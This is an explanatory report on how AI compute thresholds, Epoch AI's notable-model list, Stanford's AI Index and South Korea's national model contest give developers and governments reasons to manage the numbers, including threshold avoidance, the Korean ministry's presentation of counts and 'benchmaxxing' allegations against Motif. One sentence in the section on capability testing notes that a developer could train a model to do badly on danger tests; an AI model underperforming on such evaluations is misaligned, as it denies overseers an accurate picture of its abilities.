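# How AI Model Lists, Leaderboards and Compute Thresholds Change What Developers Build and Disclose

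## How a measure of AI models becomes a target

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A developer who stops at 0.9 × 10^25 operations normally avoids duties that would apply at 1.1 × 10^25, including testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

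The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the program on huge quantities of text or other data. New models appear constantly and few people can examine one closely, so governments, researchers and customers sort them by simple measures. A compute threshold such as the EU's determines which models fall under a law. Leaderboards rank models by test scores or users' votes. Trackers keep public databases or indexes of models. One tracker, the research group Epoch AI, marks a model as "notable" if it meets any of several criteria, such as citations or training cost.

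Measures of AI models began largely as record-keeping. Some now affect a developer's finances, prestige or legal duties, which gives the developer a reason to care about the number itself, apart from what it was meant to indicate. A government that cites its count of notable models as proof of national standing has a similar reason. It is harder to establish how often anyone acts on these reasons than to show that they exist.

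### Counting operations

Compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, and people often confuse the two. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car travels and the chip's rating to how fast the car can go.

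Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For language models a rule of thumb does well enough:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change to reduce the error takes about twice as much again, another 4. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

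6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 63% of the EU threshold. With the same parameters, the developer would reach 10^25 at about 24 trillion tokens. (Some models use only a part of their parameters on each token, and N then counts only that part.)

An outsider who knows neither N nor D can sometimes estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would perform the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days.

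Regulators like to base thresholds on training compute for practical reasons. Developers have to plan their compute before they train, so they can tell in advance whether a law will apply to them. In principle, a regulator could check the figure cheaply afterwards by working back from cloud bills, since cloud companies already charge by the chip-hour. Training compute also tracks capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute rises, although practical skills improve less evenly. And since large training runs cost many millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

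An alternative is to test each model for dangerous abilities. This comes closer to what regulators worry about, but it happens after the developer has paid to train the model. Evaluators also have no standard method, and a developer could train a model to do badly on these tests.

Compute is a loose proxy for risk, and the industry has not agreed on what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's total also includes later refinements. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and their co-authors describe thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary tools".

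*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also argues that developers can't easily avoid a compute threshold, because cutting compute cuts capability. This is right for a developer who wants the strongest model in the world, but the argument is much weaker for one whose model would take 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If error changes smoothly with compute, that developer could train on 5% less text and lose very little capability.

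### Goodhart, Campbell and the law schools

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked. He drew a general lesson in a paper for a Sydney conference that July, where the Reserve Bank of Australia places the first reference to Goodhart's law. Any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", in wording that Goodhart (2006) still used three decades later. He had meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", according to a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The version most people now quote, "When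 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a darker conclusion at about the same time, in a paper on American social programmes that a journal later reprinted as Campbell (2011). The more officials use an indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, some jurisdictions judged their police by the share of crimes solved. Officers made this figure less accurate by leaving complaints unrecorded. They also undermined justice by helping burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to other, unsolved burglaries. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

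Sociologists use a broader term, reactivity, for the way people change their behaviour because they are being measured. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines it through American law schools and their annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Some schools manipulated their numbers, for example by steering applicants with weak test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out. Schools also moved money into scholarships for high scorers, and applicants responded to the rankings too, so a trivial difference in rank one year could lead to a real difference in the students who enrolled the next.

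### What a developer can do about a threshold

The developer whose next model would land at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, to use that example again, can build a different model by training on less text or with fewer parameters. In an example Campbell borrowed from the literature on planning, Soviet nail factories also changed their product to suit the measure. They made their largest nails when planners measured output by weight and their smallest when planners counted items.

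The company can also leave the model as it is and label a further round of training as a separate product, or release the model before the rule takes effect. American police forces did something similar during President Nixon's crackdown on crime, when they lowered crime rates partly by moving offences into less serious categories.

The company also controls what it discloses. If it publishes neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens, outsiders lack both inputs to the formula. A developer that wants a place on a list of large models has the opposite incentive, and may publish figures it would otherwise have withheld.

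Finally, the company can lobby whoever has the power to change the measure, such as the European Commission, which can amend the Act's threshold. A small change to a definition can take a class of models out of a law's reach without any change to the models. For example, California's legislature amended its AI safety bill SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it in 2024, so that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be covered only if the compute had also cost over $100 million.

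These responses do different kinds of damage. Withholding or doctoring a figure makes the measure less accurate for everyone who uses it, while training a smaller model leaves it accurate because the compute really is lower.

Some responses do no damage because they are what the rule maker wanted. If a tracker hopes to encourage openness and a developer publishes its training details to get listed, the list has worked. A model made slightly smaller to stay under a compute threshold is a less clear case. Legislators who wanted to discourage very large training runs can be content with it, but those who wanted information about capable models have lost it, since a nearly identical model now goes unreported. Bommasani and Singer advise deciding on the desired outcome first, then choosing a threshold to suit it, with some way to replace the metric later. In his account of the law, Goodhart remarked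 that authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, and may go easy on manipulation that helps them do so.

### Telling a response from a coincidence

A single model at 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP does not show that developers are avoiding the threshold, because some models would fall just below it even without the law. A cluster of models there is stronger evidence, particularly if there is a gap just above the threshold. Economists call this pattern bunching. The figures below are invented and use a threshold of 10 × 10^24 (10^25) FLOP.

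| Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Models expected from the trend | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 26 | 26 |
| 8 to 9 | 23 | 23 |
| 9 to 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 to 11 | 18 | 5 |
| 11 to 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 12 to 13 | 14 | 14 |

The row just below the threshold has 15 more models than the trend predicts, and the two rows above the threshold have 15 fewer in total. This suggests that 15 models that would have landed just over the threshold ended up just under it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a count that averages 20 rarely reaches 35. With a tenth as many models, chance would be a plausible explanation, because where the trend predicts two models, three or more will turn up about one time in three. Counts of the largest AI models are closer to two than to 20, so bunching among them is hard to distinguish from chance.

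The best-studied real case comes from French labour law. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and introduce profit-sharing, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax data on all French firms. On logarithmic axes, the number of firms normally falls in a straight line as size increases. The French line bulges up to 49 employees, dips from 50 to about 59, and then resumes at a lower level. Firms also tend to stay just below the threshold. Of those with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, while only 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size. Garicano and colleagues used the shape of the curve to estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent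 of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the economy about 3.4% of GDP.

But employers report their own headcount on their tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. When they compared the two figures for each firm, the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, under-reporting by two jumped among firms with 51, and so on, each time by just enough to declare 49. Firms risked little because a wrong headcount carried no tax penalty, and they benefited because the declared figure was often the only one that a trade union could look up. In the fuller working paper, *Under-Reporting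 of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) concluded that the threshold may have done little to hold back firms' growth.

The dispute is not fully settled. Garicano and colleagues had also examined payroll data and still found a jump at 50, though a weaker one, and their cost estimate depends mainly on the lower line beyond the valley rather than on the spike. Still, it is hard to see what could produce the staircase except deliberate under-reporting, so much of the spike seems to reflect what firms reported rather than their actual size.

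The French dispute applies fairly directly to AI models. Bunching in a self-reported figure can show that people responded to a threshold, but finding out whether they changed the product or only the figure they reported takes a second measurement that they don't control. The absence of bunching is also weak evidence that they didn't respond. Garicano and colleagues calculated that if the error in their employment figures had been roughly three times as large, a reader could hardly have seen the law's effect on a graph. Outside estimates of training compute can easily be that rough.

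Timing can also help rule out coincidence, which is a poor explanation if models cluster under a threshold only after a government announces it and disperse after its repeal. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. But other things change at the same time. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that pace a cluster can break up simply because models outgrow the threshold.

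A comparison group helps with this. Goodhart could compare the monetary relationships that central banks had chosen as targets with those they had not. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 disturbed both, but disturbed the targeted ones more. Campbell compared two counts in Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

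The most direct evidence is a document in which somebody states a motive, such as an internal email, a contract or a regulatory filing. Campbell's paper includes a rare example of a stated motive. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on the pupils' gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on that test, and they replied that everyone had agreed to aim for higher scores on it. AI companies seldom explain their motives so plainly, and their public explanations need more caution than their private ones, because a company that dislikes a rule has good reason to blame it for delays that had other causes.

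## South Korea and the list of notable AI models

In April 2024, Stanford University's annual AI Index counted no South Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses). The Korean science ministry publicly disputed the count. Two years later, the index ranked Korea third in the world for "notable" models. The ministry presented the ranking as a success for government policy, then asked for further checks, and Korea's count of notable models rose from five to eight.

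No legal duty depends on these counts, but the Korean government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, so a table that already ranks Korea third is useful to the government. Readers need to know how a model gets onto the list to judge whether the ministry corrected a mistake or just tried to raise Korea's count.

### How a model becomes notable

Stanford takes its count of notable models from Epoch AI's database, which held 3,545 models in June 2026. Epoch AI adds a model if reliable documents show that it exists, it learns from data, and somebody actually trained it. A model counts as notable if it also meets at least one of six criteria. The table compares the current notability criteria, from Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, with those in its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024.

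| Criterion | February 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | No such criterion | Over $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or at least 1% of the costliest model so far, whichever is greater |
| Use | "Significant use" | Over 1 million monthly active users |
| Performance | Improves on the state of the art on a recognised benchmark | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark |
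| History | Historical relevance | Historical significance equivalent to the criteria above |
| Staff judgement | No such criterion | At least as notable as models that meet the other criteria |

The performance criterion is broad enough that a model can be notable for being the best at something quite narrow. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark, or standard test, if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and many specialised tests meet one of these conditions. Staff can also use their discretion to list, for example, a model that is unusually good for its price even though others score higher. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers the version that took the most compute, but it also lists others that are notable in their own right.

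Epoch AI could have made the changes in the table at any time between February 2024 and June 2026. Its *Changelog* has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions the citation or cost figures. In July 2026 the database's main page still gave the old figure of 1,000 citations, next to a cost test of $1 million.

The changes matter for Korea because they make it easier for well-funded companies to qualify without widely cited research. In early 2024, a Korean company that trained a large model and published one little-cited technical report had no obvious way onto the list unless the model led a benchmark or attracted many users. Under the current criteria, it can qualify by spending enough. Some of Korea's rise may therefore be due to the new criteria rather than the models, although nobody can say how much without knowing when the criteria changed.

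Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated search, news coverage and its staff's reading. It tries to add the most prominent ones within days, but the rest can take months. Anyone, including a government, can email Epoch AI about a missing model. In early 2024, outsiders could also submit entries through a form for the database manager to review, and Epoch AI paid bounties to people who identified missing systems.

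### From a list to a national ranking

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces the AI Index, which it says governments around the world rely on. To count models by country, HAI takes a snapshot of Epoch AI's list on a particular day. It credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in three countries counts three times. The 2026 report's counts first appeared in its chapter *Research and Development* (2026), where HAI warns that the list is a manual selection and "not a census of all AI models".

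The first count for any year also tends to be too low. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 89 notable models for 2023, while the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gave 119 for the same year. Epoch AI keeps adding older models and may have marked others as notable under its newer criteria.

An error of this size hardly affects the United States or China, which have dozens of models each. Other countries have so few that a single model can change their rank. In the 2025 report, Korea tied with Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia at one model each, a position the ministry later described as fourth place.

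### None in 2024, one in 2025

The 2024 report contained two counts of models released in 2023, and Korea was missing from both. One used Epoch AI's list of notable models and counted 61 from the United States and 15 from China. The other used Ecosystem Graphs, a community resource at Stanford that tracks foundation models, and counted 109 from the United States and 20 from China.

Korean newspapers and commentators mixed up the count of foundation models with the count of notable models. The Asia Business Daily (2024) reported that Korea had developed no foundation models, then added that even Egypt had two models on the notable list. Kim Ju-ho, a computing professor at the Korean university KAIST, wrote in *Where is our AI command center?* that Korea had no foundation model and trailed Egypt, but Egypt appears only in the count of notable models.

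The official protest was mainly about Ecosystem Graphs and the claim that Korea had no foundation models. The ministry responded by naming three, Naver's HyperCLOVA X, LG's Exaone 2.0 and Samsung's Gauss. Ha Jung-woo, who headed AI research at the internet company Naver, complained that Stanford had relied on a paper by its own researchers that left out many major models. He pointed out that HyperCLOVA had nearly 100 citations and dozens of related papers, as Lee (2024) reported in *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director*.

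The protest was justified on foundation models. Korean companies had some, and Stanford HAI had warned in a footnote that Ecosystem Graphs might underreport models from South Korea and China. The case against the notable list was weaker. A hundred citations was a tenth of what Epoch AI then required, and being large and commercially available wasn't a criterion. Epoch AI's training cost estimates in the same chapter included the original HyperCLOVA, from 2021, so it hadn't overlooked Korea altogether. The chart of notable models also shows only ten countries, the last with two models, so a country missing from it could have had one notable model or none.

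Not everyone in Korea thought the ministry should have protested. Kim argued that Korean developers should publicise their work in English and through technical blogs and conferences "instead of correcting errors in reports from the outside". *The Sad Reality of Domestic AI* (Dr. Kim's Network, 2024) was harsher, describing the complaints to Stanford as a distraction from Korean companies' failure to make a global impact.

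The 2025 report listed one Korean model, LG's EXAONE 3.5, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) called Korea's earlier count of zero "humiliating" and the new entry a partial redemption.

### Five in 2026, then eight

By the time of the next report, the government had a direct stake in the number of Korean models on the list. In the summer of 2025 it had launched a contest for state support to build a Korean foundation model. It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, and NC AI, a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft.

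Stanford HAI's 2026 report, released on April 13, listed five Korean models, which put the country in third place. The ministry publicised the result the same day. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said, "National-level support for strengthening AI competitiveness is already producing results" (*Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models*, The Korea Times, 2026).

Ten days later the ministry announced that Stanford would correct the figure to eight. It said the report had left out Korean models and that the correction followed the ministry's request for additional verification. According to DigitalToday (2026), the eight were LG's K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE Deep and EXAONE Path 2.0; Upstage's Solar Open 100B; NC AI's VARCO; SK Telecom's A.X K1; and a version of Naver's HyperCLOVA X. Five came from the state's contest, one from each team. The ministry took the change as a sign of global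 recognition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

Stanford HAI did make the correction, but it recounted every country rather than just adding three models to Korea's total.

| Notable models released in 2025 | First version (snapshot of February 12) | Revised version (snapshot of April 22) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
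| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each | 1 each |
| Singapore | Not shown | 1 |
| All notable models | 95 | 102 |

Korea stayed third, and its gap with the United States widened from 45 models to 51. In a footnote, Stanford HAI gave the date of the new snapshot and repeated its usual remark that Epoch AI continually adds models, but didn't explain the recount. The revision also corrected at least one unrelated error, an estimate of the water used to run a chatbot that was ten times too high when expressed as a population's drinking water needs.

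The country counts in the table rose by 18 in total, but the number of notable models rose by only seven. New models alone could explain this only if they averaged more than two countries each. More likely, Epoch AI or Stanford HAI also assigned countries to models already on the list. The Korean additions could be new models or existing entries newly credited to South Korea.

LG had four models in both versions, presumably the same four, so the three additions must have come from the other four companies on the ministry's list, whose models were all from the state's contest. The additions may well have been missing in February because the list lagged behind releases. SK Telecom (2025), for instance, unveiled A.X K1 on December 28, less than seven weeks before Stanford's first snapshot.

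The contest continued in 2026 with four teams, after the startup Motif Technologies joined and Naver and NC AI left. On August 11 the ministry announced that Epoch AI had listed all four teams' latest models as notable: Motif-3, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2 250B. Bae said they demonstrated technology of a global standard. The ministry also said that only the United States, China and Korea had notable models from 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026).

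That last claim may not hold for long. Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models, and in the revised count for 2025 five other places had one model each, so a single late addition from any of them would make the claim out of date.

### What 40 billion won could buy

The ministry began the contest with a budget of 200 billion won for five teams, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*. That is an average of 40 billion won per team, or about $30 million at the exchange rate in Nam's (2026) *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Developers are mainly interested in support for renting GPUs, the specialised chips that train AI models, but the state also supports buying and preparing data.

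Epoch AI's cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater, so it rises above $1 million once any model has cost more than $100 million. Stanford HAI's 2024 report estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, which would set the threshold at $1.9 million. The table shows what share of $30 million a team would have to spend on training one model to reach the threshold. Apart from Gemini Ultra's, the costs in the first column are hypothetical.

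| Cost of the costliest model | Bar for a listing | Share of a $30 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | 3% |
| $191 million (Gemini Ultra) | $1.9 million | 6% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 17% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 33% |
| $3 billion | $30 million | 100% |

A team can't spend its whole budget on one training run, because it also uses rented GPUs for trial runs, failed runs, data preparation and refining the model afterwards, and some GPUs sit idle between jobs. Epoch AI estimates a model's cost from the number and type of chips, how heavily the developer used them and how long training took, so a rental bill for several months can be many times the figure that counts towards a listing.

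A.X K1 gives an idea of the scale. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them on each token. If SK Telecom had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the usual formula would give

6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This takes about 1.4 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $2.8 million, which is less than a tenth of $30 million. That would exceed the threshold based on Gemini Ultra's cost, but it would fall short if the costliest model had cost more than $280 million.

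So a state-backed team could probably get a model listed by doing one reasonably large training run, whether or not the model was any good. The Korean models may have qualified this way, but in its August announcement, as Shin & Kim summarise it, the ministry didn't specify which criterion each model had met. The models are very unlikely to have collected 5,000 citations within months of release, but some could have qualified through a benchmark result, their number of users or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

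### A correction or a managed indicator

There is good evidence that the April correction fixed a real omission. Epoch AI acknowledges its reporting lag, and the first count for 2023 was also well below the later one. American and Chinese counts rose in the same recount without any known request from their governments. The correction did not raise South Korea's rank. The ministry could ask for a check, but it didn't control the criteria or the decision.

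The ministry was also managing an indicator, at least in how it chose and presented the numbers. It credited national support for the first count of five, but if LG's four models were the same in both versions, only two of those five came from the state's contest. It also preferred the more flattering count, which ranked Korea third for models released in 2025. When the country's Software Policy & Research Institute counted models from all years on Epoch AI's list, Korea ranked tenth, with 17 out of 948 as of November 2025. The institute's own headline finding, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Has the Highest Share of Open-Source AI Models*, was that Korea led the world in the share of its models that were open-source (10 out of 17).

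These two readings are compatible. A government can be right that a model is missing even if it went looking only because a higher total makes good publicity. But this kind of checking raises only that country's count. Suppose two countries each have eight models that deserve a listing, and Epoch AI has found four from each. If one government reports its missing four, its country leads eight to four, even though every entry on the list is correct. Stanford HAI reduced this problem by taking a new snapshot for every country, but a new snapshot can include only the models Epoch AI has found by then.

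There is no public evidence that Korean developers gamed the threshold by making a model larger, changing its release date or altering its reported figures to get on the list. The list did give them a harmless reason to document their models well, since Epoch AI needs reliable documents before it can add a model.

### What a listing leaves out

A model is either notable or not, so the count gives equal weight to very different achievements. EXAONE Path 2.0, a specialised model that analyses tissue images, adds as much to Korea's total as a general language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. LG's four entries also count the same as one model from each of four companies, even though the latter would suggest a broader industry.

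The count is also a poor measure of whether anyone builds on the models. Lee (2026) reports in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* that Korean developers published 1,845 AI models on the sharing platform Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and that 49.3% of them were adaptations of Chinese models. Only 14.9% used a Korean one. The Chinese models attracted developers because of their low cost and ease of adaptation, and a national total of notable models measures neither.

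The government also can't use the total to judge whether it is meeting its own goal. The contest is supposed to produce a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, as Nam (2026) noted in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. A model could meet Epoch AI's cost criterion while falling far below that level.

The four models listed in August had different scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry's evaluators ranked the models differently. On August 18, a week after celebrating all four listings, the ministry eliminated Motif from the contest, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive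 next cut* (Lee, 2026).

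## South Korea's national model contest and the Artificial Analysis index

The contest that eliminated Motif runs in rounds of about six months. At the end of each round, the ministry scores every team's model out of 100, and the weakest teams lose their state support. The rest keep that support and their official standing as builders of a national model. Motif fell 3.2 points short of keeping its support. The support includes rented GPUs, which an official in August 2026 valued at about 40 billion won per team for six months (Kim, 2026, *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*).

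The ministry calls its criteria a "moving target" and revises them with the teams for each round. One of its directors explained in Money Today's *Why are we falling behind* that the ministry wanted original models in the first round and models that people could use in the second.

### The originality rule

The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud in January 2026 because its model broke the contest's originality rule. The rule requires teams to train their models from scratch, with their own architecture, data and training process. They may use open-source tools, but they must start from newly initialised weights (parameters), not ones someone else has trained. Naver had used open-source encoders, which turn video and sound into numbers a model can process. The encoders' licences allowed this, but the ministry faulted Naver for not resetting and retraining the weights, according to The Korea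 Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

NC AI lost its place in the same round. The ministry had planned to keep four teams but had only three left, so it opened an extra place. Naver declined to compete for it, and Motif later won it. Critics complained that the government had changed its rules midway.

The originality rule affects how developers build models more directly than any score does. A developer would normally reuse a free encoder and use the computing time for something else, but a team that wants to stay in the contest has to train its own, even if the free one is just as good. The ministry says Korea should control its national model without depending on anyone's licence, which is a weak reason to reject components whose licences already permit the use. The rule makes more sense if the aim is for Korean engineers to learn to build every part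 themselves.

The teams also chose some of the first round's tests themselves. Of the 40 points for benchmarks, 10 came from tests by the state-run National Information Society Agency (NIA), 20 from 13 widely used tests, and 10 from tests that each team had proposed for its own model. LG and Upstage both got full marks on the tests they had proposed. LG won the round with 90.2 points.

### What the index measures

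For the second round, the ministry kept the NIA tests and replaced the rest with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis is a private company in San Francisco, founded in 2024, that compares AI models by ability, speed and price. It runs every test itself rather than relying on developers' reported scores.

The version in use that August, 4.1.1, combined nine tests in four groups. An adjunct professor at Gachon University, 이 (2026), in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, gives the weights as

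index = 0.34 × agents + 0.24 × coding + 0.24 × scientific reasoning + 0.18 × general.

In the agent tests, a model must complete a job in several steps, often with software tools. One test uses practical tasks from 44 occupations. All nine tests in the index are in English, so good Korean does not raise a model's score.

The ministry in effect divided the index score by four to get contest points, so the index was worth up to 25 of the contest's 100 points. A team that raised its average on the agent tests by ten points would gain 3.4 points on the index and 0.85 points in the contest.

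### How Motif lost

Motif scored 47 on the index, the best result of any developer outside the United States and China, while its rivals scored 31 to 37. In the contest as a whole, SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points, followed by Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8. The ministry at first published only the leader and the average for each part, which *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists. Motif's scores came out separately.

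| Part of the score | Maximum | Highest | Average | Motif | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.5 | 11.9 | About 4 |
| NIA tests | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.1 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.8 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.0 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
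| Total | 100 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) | 68.8 | 65.8 | 4.8 |

Motif came last in everything except the index. It complained that the ministry had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points in the contest. But a lead on any measure worth a quarter of the total would shrink by that much, and the index still separated the teams more than any other row of the table. The experts could award up to 35 points, but their scores for the best and worst teams differed by only 2.4.

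Motif would have needed a score of about 60 on the index to catch LG, about 13 points more than it had. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world, had 61 in early September. So a team whose model users disliked could hardly have won a place through the index alone.

The users' ratings decided the result. Without their 25 points, Motif would have had 51.7 points and LG at most 50.8. The ministry said that the public's ratings made no difference, which is true if only those are removed, since Motif would still have trailed LG by 1.3 points. If the startup heads' ratings were removed as well, Motif would have finished ahead of LG and avoided elimination.

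The conversion formula also affected the result. If the ministry had given the best team on the index all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished third, about a point ahead of LG, and LG would have been eliminated. 이 defends the ministry's formula because nobody knows exactly what a gap of 16 index points means in practice. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also applies to a three-point gap in 49 people's ratings.

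Usability depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself. Kim (2026), in *National AI Team Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'*, doubted that a company of about 30 people should face the same usability test as competitors with large organisations and existing customers. Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were rating, since a familiar name might have helped its rivals.

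### The objection

Motif initially accepted the result. It changed its mind after press reports described its model as good at the index and little else, according to Money Today (2026). In a six-page objection filed on August 27, it asked for detailed scores, the conversion method and the criteria behind the experts' and users' ratings. It also wanted to know why the experts had asked whether foreign investors held voting shares in the company. Motif said it wasn't trying to get back into the contest.

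The ministry published fuller scores that night. It said that it had agreed the criteria with all four teams and announced them before the evaluation, and that no team had objected (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*). This defence answers the charge that the ministry invented the weights to suit the result, but it does not explain how the experts reached their marks, which was Motif's question.

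*Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement* (Kim, 2026) reports that the agency that handles appeals sent Motif a one-word decision, "Dismissed", on September 10. The agency gave no reasons, though a ministry official said staff would meet the company to explain. Motif had already decided to stay out of the third round.

### Whether Motif trained for the test

Even before the result, people in the industry suspected some teams of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model so closely to particular tests that its scores overstate its general ability. *돈으로 사는 벤치마크 점수…AI 성능평가 공정성 우려* (남, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an American data company was offering Korean developers maths problems at about 300,000 won each and telling them that Korean firms had already bought 5,000. At that price, 5,000 problems would cost about 1.5 billion won, less than 4% of the value of six months of state-funded GPUs for one team.

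The suspicion focused on Motif because of AfterQuery, an American company that may or may not be the supplier already mentioned. AfterQuery tests a client's model on benchmarks, finds its weak areas and sells data and training methods to improve them. It reportedly approached the contest's teams around the time of a machine-learning conference in Korea that July. It later described itself on LinkedIn as the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and advertised the model's results on four benchmarks (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*). Two of the four were in the index at the time, and a third had been in it earlier.

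Motif's chief executive did not dispute that the company had used AfterQuery's data. He said that AfterQuery sells many kinds of agent tasks, that a generally useful model needs such data, and that the score rose because the model had become a better agent. His explanation is plausible. Customers want models that can do agent tasks, which is partly why these tasks carry the most weight in the index, so a developer with no interest in the contest might have bought the same data.

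The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate the allegation. It replied that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the allegation out of its scoring. Artificial Analysis says it examines models' answers, reasoning, activity logs and score patterns for signs of tuning to a particular test. But it would not say whether it had ever found such signs, or what it would do to a model's score if it did, according to 김 (2026), in *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"*.

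This kind of check can catch a developer who has trained on the actual questions, because the model may give correct answers without reasoning that leads to them, or fail when an examiner rewords a question. It is much less useful against a developer who has bought thousands of similar tasks. That model has learned to do tasks of that kind, so its score on them is genuine, but it may not do as well on other tasks. An industry source quoted by 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, pointed out that Artificial Analysis receives only a model's output, which doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model.

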